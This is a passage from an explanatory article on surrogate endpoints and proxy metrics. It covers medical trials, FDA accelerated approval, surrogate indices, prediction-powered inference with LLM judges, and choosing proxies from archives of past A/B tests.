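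Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, calculated how far a new drug would have to lower blood pressure, which many consider the best surrogate in medicine, before one could confidently predict fewer strokes. They used 18 trials that compared blood pressure drugs with a placebo or no treatment. The drug would have to lower systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, by at least 7.4 mmHg more than the control treatment. For diastolic pressure, the lower reading, the threshold was 2.6 mmHg.

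The trial-level R² was 0.37 for systolic pressure and 0.58 for diastolic, well below the 0.69 that Buyse and colleagues rejected. These values are low partly because of noise. One trial had just five strokes in each group, so its estimated effect on strokes was mostly chance. Errors in measuring blood pressure also lower R². When Lassere and colleagues assumed that 40% of the variation in systolic effects was measurement error, R² rose to 0.61, while the threshold fell only from 7.4 to 5.9 mmHg.

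R² also measures how well the surrogate predicts differences in the size of the benefit, and a surrogate can do that poorly even if it always predicts the direction correctly. The treated group had a lower stroke rate in all 18 trials, by between 2% and 45%. The drop in systolic pressure was smaller than 7.4 mmHg in eight of the 17 trials that reported it. Smaller reductions may well help, but we can't confidently predict from the past trials that they will.

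Blood pressure has probably remained a reliable surrogate because so many different drugs lower it. The trials included diuretics, beta blockers, calcium channel blockers and two other classes, which work in different ways and have different side effects. If they all reduce strokes, the most likely reason is that they all lower blood pressure. The drugs in CAST all belonged to a single class, so every patient whose irregular heartbeats they suppressed would also have been exposed to whatever harm that class caused. However, the blood pressure trials don't cleanly compare classes, because only one of the 18 used a single class throughout.

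The result also applies only to strokes. Lassere and colleagues found no threshold at which lower blood pressure predicted fewer deaths, either from cardiovascular disease (systolic R² = 0.15) or from all causes (systolic R² = 0.06). These trials therefore don't show that blood pressure is a valid surrogate for survival.

### Progression-free survival in cancer

Cancer trials often measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. Overall survival counts only deaths and takes longer to measure. Trials usually report a treatment's effect on each measure as a hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that, at any given moment, the event occurs in the treatment group at 80% of the control group's rate.

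How well a surrogate endpoint predicts the outcome it stands in for depends heavily on the cancer and the treatment. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in randomized clinical trials* pooled 61 trials with 36,034 patients. The trials tested immune checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* covers a blood cancer, and *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* covers cancers that have spread to only a few places.

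| Cancer and treatment | Trial-level R² |
|---|---|
| Advanced ovarian cancer, chemotherapy (time to progression) | 0.94 |
| Advanced solid tumours, checkpoint inhibitor with chemotherapy | 0.74 |
| Cancer with few metastases, treatment aimed at the metastases | 0.64 |
| Advanced solid tumours, checkpoint inhibitor alone | 0.58 |
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, first treatment | 0.56 |
| Advanced solid tumours, checkpoint inhibitor with other treatments | 0.01 to 0.22 |

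(The last row is the range over several versions of the surrogate and effect measure.) Across the three rows for checkpoint inhibitors, a single class of drug, R² falls from 0.74 to almost zero depending on what doctors combine the drug with. A high R² for the combination with chemotherapy therefore gives little reason to trust progression-free survival in a trial of a new combination. Oba, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) describe an analysis of 4,069 patients from 20 trials in advanced stomach cancer that found only a moderate correlation and could not validate the surrogate.

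Researchers don't agree on how high R² should be. The liver cancer study *Surrogacy of one-year survival for overall survival in advanced hepatocellular carcinoma* uses a cut-off of 0.6, which the eye trial would have passed. The estimates are also imprecise. For cancers with few metastases, the R² from the 18 trials could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. Their surrogate threshold effect is a hazard ratio of 0.79, so a treatment would have to cut the rate of progression or death by at least 21% to predict longer survival. But when the trials are grouped by the number of metastases they allowed, the threshold ranges from 0.80 to 0.54, and one of those groups has only three trials.

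Some of the correlation exists because deaths count as events in both measures. The surrogate may also work best where it saves the least time. In the ovarian trials, most patients died within a year of progression, and Buyse and colleagues expected the earlier endpoint to save only a modest amount of time. If patients live for years after progression, the surrogate would save much more time, but there is also more time for later treatments and unrelated illnesses to affect how long they live.

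One compromise is a later surrogate, progression-free survival 2 (PFS2), which runs until the cancer progresses a second time, after the patient has moved on to the next treatment. Filis, Filis and colleagues (2026) write in *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* that earlier analyses found an adequate correlation with overall survival, but that nobody had examined breast cancer specifically.

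### Accelerated approval

Regulators have to decide whether to approve a drug that improves a surrogate before anyone knows whether it helps patients. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster clinical trials, traces the FDA's approach to a distinction that FDA official Robert Temple drew in the 1980s. A validated surrogate, such as blood pressure for stroke, can support full approval, while one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support provisional approval. Provisional approval became the accelerated approval pathway in 1992, during the HIV epidemic. The company can sell the drug while it runs confirmatory trials to test whether patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they do not.

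The FDA gave bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Several randomised trials then found significant side effects and no improvement in survival, and the FDA revoked the approval for that use, according to a Health News Review article quoted by the statistician Andrew Gelman. The Institute for Progress reports that progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer.

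The most disputed recent case is amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab because it cleared amyloid, although several large trials of other treatments had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow cognitive decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage of the drug, which cost $56,000 a year, and the drug later left the market. Two newer antibodies that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, have since slowed decline modestly in large trials. These results make amyloid a more plausible surrogate than it was in 2021, but they do not show that the amount of amyloid a drug removes predicts how much it helps.

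Osteoporosis drugs are meant to prevent fractures, but fractures are infrequent, so trials that count them are slow. On 19 December 2025 the FDA qualified bone mineral density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials, so any company can now use it in them. Qualification requires evidence from several randomised trials that effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome, much as Buyse and colleagues proposed. The project began in 2013 and needed no new trials, because researchers had been measuring bone density for decades. Only four other surrogates are going through the FDA's qualification programme.

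The FDA holds older surrogates to a much lower standard. It keeps a list of surrogates that it accepts largely on the basis of past practice. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis that compared effects on the surrogate with effects on patients. Only three of the other 15 had consistently strong associations between the two.

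### Speed and waiting

Shorter trials can help patients who would die or deteriorate before a long trial ends. They also affect which drugs companies develop. A patent usually starts running long before approval, so a longer trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competition, and companies avoid diseases in which the outcome takes many years. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where 92% of approvals relied on surrogates, with solid tumours, where 53% did. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that reaching the market a year sooner raises such investment by between 7% and 23%. The two groups of cancers differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish how much of the gap is due to surrogates, but companies do have an incentive to invest in drugs that can reach the market sooner.

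One reason to wait is that approval is hard to reverse. The Institute for Progress summarises several analyses of cancer drugs, which found that drugs approved on surrogates usually stay on the market and covered by insurers even when later trials fail to show longer survival. Approval may also make the confirmatory trial harder to run, since patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to accept a placebo.

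The harm done by waiting for clinical outcomes depends on the disease. CAST showed that encainide and flecainide were dangerous in 22 months, with fewer than 1,500 patients, when about 200,000 people were taking the drugs. The patients had few symptoms or none, and about 97% of those on placebo were still alive after an average of ten months, so they had little to gain from early access and a lot to lose. People with HIV in 1992 had a fatal disease and few treatments, so they had much more reason to take a drug that raised their count of CD4 immune cells, even though Buyse and colleagues note that CD4 counts captured only part of what treatment did for patients.

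## Predicting a delayed outcome from early signals and correcting the prediction

Most single early signals, like CD4 counts in HIV, capture only part of a treatment's effect. Researchers can combine several signals into a forecast of the outcome and use that forecast as the proxy. If a few real outcomes are already available, researchers can use them to correct the forecast.

### The surrogate index

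Athey and colleagues call such a forecast a surrogate index. They assume a researcher with two sets of data. Historical records contain early signals S, baseline traits X and the outcome Y, but don't show who was treated. The new experiment contains the treatment, S and X, but Y hasn't happened yet. The method has three steps:

1. In the historical records, fit a model that predicts Y from S and X. This estimates E[Y | S, X].
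2. Apply the model to everyone in the new experiment, treated and untreated.
3. Subtract the untreated group's average prediction from the treated group's.

If the model is linear, the whole procedure reduces to multiplying and adding. Suppose a school programme raises maths scores by 0.2 standard deviations and reading scores by 0.1. In older records, an extra standard deviation in maths goes with a 0.05 higher probability of graduating, and one in reading with 0.03. The predicted effect on graduation is

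0.05 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. The records set the weight of each test, so the researcher doesn't have to judge which one matters more.

The result equals the true effect under three assumptions. The first is unconfoundedness: among people with the same baseline traits, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Random assignment takes care of that. The second is the surrogacy condition, which now applies to all the signals together. The third is comparability, which Athey and colleagues write as

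Y ⊥ P | S, X

where P says which dataset a person belongs to. People with the same signals and traits must have the same distribution of outcomes in the records as in the experiment. The records must also contain people like those in the experiment, or the model will have to extrapolate.

Extra signals mainly help with the surrogacy condition. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. People who click on informative advertisements often go on to buy, but a clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. An index built only on clicks, using records of informative advertisements, will therefore overpredict sales from the clickbait advertisement. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index will probably reduce the error, because people who clicked out of curiosity soon leave.

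A failure of comparability doesn't always bias the estimated effect. Suppose pupils in the new experiment are 5 points less likely to graduate than pupils in the records with the same scores. The predictions for both groups are then 5 points too high, and the error cancels in step 3. But a change in a coefficient doesn't cancel. If the coefficient on maths has halved to 0.025 since the records were made, the programme raises graduation by only 0.8 points, but the index still predicts 1.3. The less a treatment changes test scores, the smaller this error is.

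Continuing treatments are harder. A new ranking algorithm that is still running in month six can affect users in ways that don't show up in any signal from the first two weeks. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* extends the approach to such cases with a model that uses treatment assignments as well as short-term metrics and user attributes. The model outperformed existing methods on two experiments at the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users.

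### A job-training programme in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a programme whose long-run results were already known. In the late 1980s, California randomly assigned welfare recipients to a job-assistance programme called GAIN. Researchers tracked their employment for 36 quarters, or nine years. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group. The programme raised the average quarterly employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points.

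For the test, Athey and colleagues set aside the long-run results from Riverside. They used three other sites (Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, with 13,725 people) as the historical records, so they ignored who had been treated there. They then predicted the nine-year effect in Riverside from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare receipt.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect on employment so far (points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (points) |
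|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. Assuming that the effect seen over the first six quarters would last gives a prediction of 11.7 points, almost twice the true effect. The index predicted 6.1 points because it was based on how well employment in those six quarters predicted employment over the following years at the other sites.

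The index also gave a more precise estimate than the nine-year data. The paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction in the standard error. The reduction in its employment results looks larger, since the standard error is 0.6 points for the index and 1.0 or 1.2 for the trial's own estimate, depending on the calculation. A forecast can be more precise than the real outcome here because people lose and find jobs after the sixth quarter for many reasons unrelated to the programme, which adds noise to the actual records but not to the index.

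The standard error doesn't include the error from a failed assumption. With two quarters of data, the index predicted 3.3 points with a standard error of 0.3, and the true effect was well outside the 95% confidence interval of about 2.7 to 3.9. An analyst in Riverside at that time would have had no long-run outcomes to reveal the problem, and couldn't have learned from the early data that six quarters of data would be enough when two weren't.

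Athey and colleagues used the outcomes they had set aside to check the assumptions. With six quarters of signals, treated and untreated people with the same early record differed by only 0.4 points in long-run employment, which is consistent with the surrogacy condition. The comparability assumption failed its check, because employment was 1.1 points lower among Riverside residents than among people elsewhere with the same early record and traits, a difference three times its standard error. The prediction may still have been accurate because this check detects a uniform gap between the datasets, which cancels in step 3.

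They also calculated the possible range of the effect without each assumption. It was −18.6 to +12.4 points without surrogacy and −7.6 to +19.4 without comparability, so most of the apparent precision comes from the assumptions. To address this, Athey and colleagues propose building a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in earlier studies. If six quarters of data are enough for many job-training programmes, it becomes more reasonable to rely on them for the next one.

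### Nine trials in development economics

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran the same kind of test on nine randomised trials that followed people for between 5 and 20 years. The treatments included cash grants in Uganda and Sri Lanka, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. For each trial, they estimated the long-run effect from the actual outcomes. Then they removed those outcomes, estimated the effect again using predictions from earlier survey rounds, and compared the two estimates.

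The prediction methods ranged from a regression on the single most correlated signal to machine learning on all the signals. Every method was biased in the same direction. On average, the index underestimated positive long-run effects by 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome. Its standard errors averaged 52% of those from the actual long-run data.

Bernard and colleagues attribute the bias to missing signals and to errors in the prediction model. They found some evidence that the bias was smaller for simpler interventions, but did not find that it depended on how accurately the model predicted outcomes in the historical data. The latter result fits the difference between unit-level and effect-level correlation.

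Whether a bias of 0.05 is acceptable depends on the size of the trial. Based on the two averages from these trials, the index would typically be closer to the truth than the long-run data in a trial with fewer than about 1,200 people split evenly between two groups. In a larger trial, the long-run data are precise enough to be the better guide if researchers can wait for them.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This seems fair for programmes like the ones they studied, but it assumes the unmeasured routes are beneficial. In the earlier example where a school pays for smaller classes by cutting something valuable, an index based on test scores would overestimate the effect.

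### Correcting the forecast with a few known outcomes

In many experiments, some outcomes arrive before the decision is due. The retailer with the email campaign, for example, already has final results for its earliest customers at the early review. Statisticians call these customers labelled. A method called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses labelled cases to correct for errors in a forecast. Chen writes the estimate of a treatment effect as

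τ̂ = τ̂_Y(labelled) + λ × [τ̂_Ŷ(all) − τ̂_Ŷ(labelled)]

where Y is the real outcome and Ŷ the predicted one. Each τ̂ on the right is a difference between the treated and untreated averages. The first term uses only real outcomes. The bracket is the predicted effect among all customers minus the predicted effect among the labelled ones, and λ sets how much weight it gets.

Suppose the campaign raised purchases by 1.0 percentage point among labelled customers. The model predicts an effect of 1.1 points for those customers but only 0.8 for all customers, so the labelled group seems, by chance, to slightly overstate the campaign's effect. With λ = 1, the estimate becomes 1.0 + (0.8 − 1.1) = 0.7 points.

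This works even with a poor model, provided that chance alone decides which customers are labelled. The labelled customers are then a random sample of all customers, so the two predicted effects in the bracket are equal on average, however bad the predictions are. If the model overstates the effect by 2 points for everyone, it does so in both terms and the error cancels. If its predictions are pure noise, the bracket only adds noise, and the best λ is zero. When the treated and untreated groups are similar in size and spread, the λ that gives the most precise estimate is

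λ = Cov(Y, Ŷ) / Var(Ŷ)

and researchers can estimate it from the data. A λ of zero gives the labelled-only estimate. No value of λ gives the surrogate index, because the real outcomes always stay in the formula.

A better model makes the estimate more precise. Let r be the correlation between predicted and real outcomes within each group, and π the labelled share. Chen's variance formula then implies

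variance = labelled-only variance × (1 − (1 − π)r²)

When 5% of cases are labelled, a correlation of 0.5 between prediction and outcome is equivalent to having 31% more labels. Even a fairly good model, with a correlation of 0.7, is equivalent to having only 87% more. A correlation of 0.9 is equivalent to having about 4.3 times as many.

The model that predicts a customer's outcome must not have been trained on that outcome. Otherwise the prediction for that customer will be unusually accurate, and labelled customers will no longer be comparable with the rest. Chen avoids this by splitting the customers into five parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the other four. Chen also cites a 2026 paper by Reagan Mozer showing that PPI++, the refined version of PPI that picks λ from the data, has the same structure as an estimator that survey statisticians described in 1976.

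### Seven estimators compared

In September 2026 Chen compared seven estimators in eleven kinds of simulated experiment, repeating each up to 2,000 times. The estimators were the labelled-only estimate, the surrogate index, PPI++, a single rescaled proxy, a weighted set of proxies, an estimator that models which cases get labels, and a hybrid of the index and PPI++. In most of the simulations Chen trained the index on labelled cases from the same experiment, so comparability was not an issue and the results mainly show what happens when the surrogacy condition fails.

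The table gives the results for 10,000 people with 20% of outcomes known. Coverage is how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true effect.

| Share of the effect that bypasses the proxy | Coverage of the surrogate index | Coverage of PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 68.2% | 95.5% |
| 40% | 2.1% | 95.7% |
| 60% | 0% | 95.0% |

When nothing bypasses the proxy, the index is much better. Its typical error was 2.8 times smaller than that of the labelled-only estimate, compared with 1.4 times for PPI++. In a simulation of the retailer's calendar, the index was slightly more precise at week 2.5 than the full data at week 6. A retailer that trusts the surrogacy condition can therefore use the index to decide three and a half weeks early. If it doesn't trust the condition, it can use PPI++, which saved about half a week in the simulation.

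Chen also tested an index trained on historical records. The slope relating the index to the outcome was 0.5 in those records but 0.7 in the new experiment. Coverage fell to 31%, although the surrogacy condition held perfectly in the new experiment.

### Violations too small to detect

Chen tests for violations of the surrogacy condition by checking for a gap between the index and PPI++ estimates. With 10,000 people, the index's coverage falls below 90% once about 9% of the effect bypasses the proxy, but the test doesn't detect the violation in at least half of experiments until about 37% does. With 100,000 people, these thresholds are 3% and 16%.

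With ten times as many people, the smallest damaging bypass effect and the smallest detectable one both shrink to roughly a third of their size, so there is still a range of effects that are large enough to do damage but too small to detect. Chen located both ends of this range in only one type of simulation, and other types of violation may behave differently.

A team might report the index only when the check finds no problem. When 20% or 40% of the effect bypassed the proxy, this rule's intervals contained the true effect only about 70% of the time.

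The Hillstrom email experiment on 64,000 customers shows how a violation this small arises. Nobody bought anything without visiting the website. The emails raised the share of customers who visited from 10.6% to 16.7%, but they also raised the share of visitors who bought something, from 5.4% to 6.4%. A model given only visit data has to use one purchase rate for all visitors, about 6.1%. Multiplying that by the 6.1-point rise in visits gives an estimated 0.37-point rise in the share of customers who bought something, compared with 0.50 points in the full data.

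This gap of about 0.12 points is the 24.9% error that Chen's check detected in only 11% of random splits. Chen hid the purchases of 80% of customers at random, which left the labelled-only estimate with a standard error of about 0.16 points, so a gap of 0.12 could easily be due to chance. PPI++ had 97.2% coverage on the same data, but it was only 3% more precise than an estimate that ignored the website visits.

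Chen also drew random subsamples of different sizes from Criteo's advertising experiment with 14 million users and kept 20% of the outcomes in each.

| Users | Coverage of the surrogate index | Coverage of PPI++ | How often the check raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 84.7% | 89.7% | 27% |
| 30,000 | 66.0% | 85.0% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 18.3% | 93.7% | 20% |
| 300,000 | 0% | 95.0% | 22% |
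| 1,000,000 | 0% | 92.0% | 56% |
| 3,000,000 | 0% | 96.7% | 100% |

With 300,000 users, the index was wrong every time, and the check usually failed to detect the error. Reliable detection required three million users here, and few companies run experiments that large.

Adding a second signal can help, but only to the extent that it captures the part of the effect the first one misses. In a simulation based on the Criteo data, an index that used only visits underestimated the effect by about 66%. Adding an engagement measure that captured half of the missing effect reduced the error to 31.5%, and adding one that captured all of it nearly eliminated the error. When half of the missing effect was still uncaptured, the check flagged a problem in fewer than 6% of cases, which is about its false alarm rate.

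### Where the correction fails

The Criteo table also shows PPI++ failing at 10,000 and 30,000 users. About 15% of the users were in the control group, and only about 2 in 1,000 of those bought anything. With 30,000 users and a fifth of the outcomes known, there are about 900 labelled control users, who make fewer than two purchases between them on average. The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that averages roughly follow a bell curve, which is badly wrong when the count is usually zero, one or two. A large total sample doesn't help if a group has almost no labelled events, so it is worth checking how many each group has.

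Labelling by date can be just as damaging. At the retailer's early review, the labelled customers are those who joined first, who may differ from later customers. In one simulation, the mix of customers changed during enrolment and different types of customer responded differently. The labelled-only estimate was 47% too low, but PPI++ was only 5% too low because the predictions accounted for most of the change. In a second simulation, the treatment's effect on purchases grew during enrolment through a route that bypassed the proxy. PPI++ was then 34% too low, with 57% coverage. When Chen labelled customers at random in the second simulation, coverage returned to 95%.

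A retailer can check part of this by comparing the traits of early and late customers and the campaign's effect on each group's website visits. It can't check whether the effect on purchases is stable, because the late customers' purchases haven't happened yet. If the effect may well be changing, the retailer should describe an early result as applying only to early customers.

Some outcomes don't exist for everyone, and collecting more labels won't fix that. For example, satisfaction after a purchase exists only for people who buy, and the campaign changes who buys, so comparing buyers in the two groups compares different kinds of people. Chen recommends using an outcome that every customer has, such as total spending with zeros included.

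For estimating effects, Chen advises committing to PPI++ as the main analysis before looking at the data, as long as labels are random and there are enough of them, and reporting the surrogate index beside it. For choosing which changes to launch, precision can matter more than freedom from bias. Chen simulated a company that runs 200 small experiments and launches every change with a significantly positive estimate. The company lost 74% of the gain it could have made by knowing every true effect when it used PPI++, and 40% when it used the index. When the proxy pointed in the wrong direction in 10% of the experiments, the loss with the index rose to 55%, still less than with PPI++. But the company then launched about three harmful changes per 200 experiments using the index, compared with fewer than one using PPI++. The index is therefore attractive mainly when harmful launches are easy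 to reverse.

PPI++ also can't be used by anyone who must decide before any outcomes have arrived. After six quarters, Riverside's officials could not have labelled anyone with a nine-year employment record, so they could only use an index or guess.

### Language models as judges

The same correction applies when outcomes are expensive rather than late. For example, companies can use one language model to grade another's answers because human raters cost much more. The grading model's grade is the prediction, the human grade is the outcome, and the budget determines how many answers people grade.

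Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations, half from the current version of a chatbot and half from a new one. A language model grades them all as acceptable or not. Human raters grade a random 500, split evenly between the versions, and find the new version's answers acceptable 4 percentage points more often. The model judge happens to favour long answers, and the new version writes longer ones. It puts the difference at 10 points in those 500 conversations and at 9 points in all 10,000. With λ = 0.7, the corrected estimate is

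4 + 0.7 × (9 − 10) = 3.3 points

compared with 9 if the company had relied on the judge alone. The preference for long answers inflates both of the judge's figures, so it largely cancels.

The estimate is still uncertain. If about half of all answers are acceptable, 500 human grades alone give a standard error of 4.5 points. Adding a judge whose grades have a correlation of 0.7 with the human grades reduces this to 3.3 points, so a difference of 3.3 points could easily be due to chance. Halving that error with the same judge would take about 2,300 human grades. A better judge, with a correlation of 0.9, would reduce it to 2.1 points with the original 500. The 9,500 conversations graded only by the judge reduce the error much less than the same number of human grades would.

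The company must also choose the 500 conversations at random. If it instead sends human raters the cases the judge found difficult, the bracket no longer averages zero. The company can correct for this if it knows how likely each conversation was to be chosen, by giving more weight to the less likely ones. Rare failures are harder to handle. If 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, 500 graded answers will include an average of 0.5 dangerous ones, and the correction fails for the same reason as in the small Criteo samples.

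Human grades also don't measure whether people will keep using the chatbot. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* distinguishes two steps, one from the model's response to the human response and one from the human response to the long-term outcome. A few hundred human labels can correct only the first step. Correcting the second requires different labels, such as records of who was still using the chatbot six months later.

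## Learning a proxy from many past experiments

A company that has run thousands of experiments can use them to learn how effects on a proxy relate to effects on the target outcome. A surrogate index built from user records instead relies on differences between people, many of which have nothing to do with the company's decisions. The company caused the differences measured in its past experiments, so they are closer to the effects it wants to predict.

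Most of these experiments are too short to show long-run effects. But Sigerson and colleagues report that at least seven platforms also run some single-feature tests for three months or more. Airbnb's pricing tests typically last four months, and Facebook ran a notifications test for over a year.

### Regressing effects on effects

As in the trial-level regressions used in medicine, each long test supplies one data point: its short-run effects and its long-run effect. With two proxies, the regression is

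long-run effect = w₁ × effect on clicks + w₂ × effect on return visits + error

Suppose a company has three long tests.

| Test | Effect on clicks | Effect on return visits | Effect on use after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2% | 0% | +0.2% |
| 2 | 0% | +1% | +0.8% |
| 3 | +1% | +1% | +0.9% |

Weights of 0.1 for clicks and 0.8 for return visits fit all three. If a new ranking raises clicks by 3% and lowers return visits by 0.5%, its predicted long-run effect is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1%. The weighted sum is a composite proxy, which the company can calculate for every short test.

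Real results never fit this neatly. A company also needs at least as many long tests as proxies to calculate the weights, and participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop said that many organisations have too few long tests.

### A slope from tests of nothing

Random assignment balances people with free evenings between the two groups only on average. In any one test, the treated group will by chance contain slightly more or fewer of them. If it has more, it will click more in the first week and use the service more six months later, so both estimated effects will be too high; if it has fewer, both will be too low. Across many tests, these correlated errors produce a positive slope between the estimated first-week and six-month effects, even if none of the treatments did anything.

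Sigerson and colleagues describe a simple way to see this, which is to reshuffle at random which users in the finished tests count as treated. These placebo tests have no true effects, but their estimated long-run effects still rise with their estimated short-run effects. The slope is roughly the one across individual users, so the method still picks up the unit-level correlation it was meant to avoid.

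If α is a test's true effect on the proxy, β its true effect on the outcome, and hats mark estimates, then

Cov(α̂, β̂) = Cov(α, β) + Cov(error in α̂, error in β̂)

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with 1,500 simulated tests. The true effects on the proxy and on the outcome each have a variance of 0.01, and their correlation is 0.2. The errors in the estimated effects each have a variance of 0.02, and their correlation is 0.7. The true effects therefore contribute 0.002 to the covariance of the estimates, and the errors contribute 0.014. Regressing the estimated effects on each other gives a slope of 0.016/0.03, or 0.53, whereas the slope between the true effects is 0.2.

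Adding more tests of the same size makes the estimate of 0.53 more precise but no more correct. Larger tests help because their errors are smaller. With four times as many users in each test, the slope would fall to 0.37.

### Splitting the users or subtracting the noise

One remedy is to split each test's users at random into two halves, then estimate the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other. A surplus of people with free evenings in one half is unrelated to any surplus in the other, so the covariance of the errors is zero on average. In the simulated example, this gives the correct covariance of 0.002. Noise also inflates the variance of the proxy effects, so that variance is replaced with the covariance between the proxy effects in the two halves, which is 0.01. Dividing 0.002 by 0.01 gives the correct slope of 0.2.

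The other remedy is to subtract the covariance of the errors, which a platform with millions of users can estimate very precisely from how the two metrics vary together across users. Subtracting it from the observed covariance gives 0.016 − 0.014 = 0.002, and subtracting the proxy's own noise from its observed variance gives 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. Tripuraneni and colleagues do this for many metrics at once with a statistical model that lets the amount of noise differ between tests. They assume that the true effects in all tests, including the new one, come from the same distribution.

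A slope of 0.2 applies to true effects, but the company has only a noisy estimate of the new test's effect on the proxy. Much of any measured gain is noise, so the best prediction in this example multiplies the measured gain by only 0.002/0.03, or about 0.07.

The correction matters less when treatments move the proxy a lot. In a set of Netflix tests, Chou found that effects on clicks varied from test to test by about 12 times their typical standard error. Splitting the users barely changed the slope.

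### Scoring the decisions

A company can also estimate how much it would have gained in its past tests by following a given decision rule, such as launching any version that significantly raises clicks. This doesn't require estimating the slope. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* that simply adding up the measured gains overstates the total. A version that comes out ahead has usually had some luck, and the same luck inflates its measured effect on the outcome.

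To solve this, they divide the users of each test into several parts. They apply the rule to all parts but one, measure how the chosen version did in the part left out, and repeat until every part has been left out once. This slightly underestimates how well the rule performs, because each decision uses less data than the real one would. Using 123 past tests at Netflix, they estimated that a new rule would have increased the total gain in the target metric by 33%, and Netflix adopted the new rule.

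Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, shows how misleading the simple tally can be. He took the noise from 262 tests at the online retailer Zalando and set every true effect to zero, so launching on a significant rise in the proxy should gain nothing. When he measured the proxy and profit on the same customers, launching on the median proxy appeared to raise profit by 0.83 standard errors. When he measured them on separate customers, the apparent gain was 0.0008 standard errors.

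### Using the noise to rank proxies

Provenzano nevertheless argues that removing the shared noise can be a mistake when a company only wants to know which candidate proxy is best, and he gives an example with two candidates.

| | Proxy A | Proxy B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of true effects with the outcome | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covariance from shared noise | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

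A is the better proxy, and it ranks first whether or not the company subtracts the noise. But with a limited number of tests, the company can only estimate the observed covariances. Subtracting the noise shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 but leaves the uncertainty in those estimates unchanged, so the company would need 16 times as many tests to rank the proxies correctly as often as before.

The argument depends on A having both the stronger true relation and the more strongly shared noise. Provenzano checked whether this pattern held for 69 candidate proxies at Zalando, with profit during the test and the following four weeks as the outcome. He measured the true relation by splitting customers into halves, and its rank correlation with the strength of the shared noise was 0.65. Proxies that move with profit across customers therefore also tended to have effects that move with profit across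 tests.

Provenzano then simulated archives like Zalando's, but with a known correct ranking of proxies. The uncorrected method ordered 82% of proxy pairs correctly. Two methods that remove all the shared noise ordered 73% and 64% correctly. A milder correction, which adjusts for noise in the proxy but leaves the shared noise in, did best at 85%. When he simulated archives without shared noise, the uncorrected method fell to 60%.

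This is good evidence about Zalando but weak evidence about other companies. Only about a tenth of the variation in the measured profit effects was real, and a few extreme tests dominated the fits so much that the effective sample size for a typical proxy was about ten tests, not 262. The candidates also overlap, since 55 of the 69 are combinations of the same 14 metrics. Among those 14, the rank correlation was 0.50, with a confidence interval that included zero. On held-out real tests, the methods finished in nearly the order the simulation predicted, but none differed from the uncorrected method by a statistically significant amount.

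Leaving the noise in could also push a bad proxy up the ranking. For example, clicks and purchases may go together across customers even though clickbait raises clicks and lowers purchases. Provenzano therefore recommends running the split-half check before deciding whether to subtract the noise. In his simulations, subtraction did better once the outcome was well measured; with 262 tests, one common form began to do better when 60% of the variation in outcome effects was real. His argument also doesn't help with predicting the size of an effect, because the shared noise still biases the prediction.

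### Sensitivity against alignment

A company wants a proxy that is sensitive, so that real effects stand out from the noise, and aligned, so that its true effects follow those on the outcome. The study of 70 metrics described in the first section found that these two qualities tend to conflict. Tripuraneni and colleagues combine them in one number, the correlation between the estimated effect on the proxy and the true effect on the outcome:

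quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects)

Here ρ is the effect-level correlation without noise. The noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of users, but the variance of the true effects stays the same, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test.

Suppose return visits have a ρ of 0.9, but in a test with 100,000 users, their noise variance is eight times the variance of their true effects. Clicks have a ρ of only 0.5, but their noise variance is a quarter of the variance of their true effects.

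| Users in the test | Quality of return visits | Quality of clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 1 million | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 10 million | 0.87 | 0.50 |

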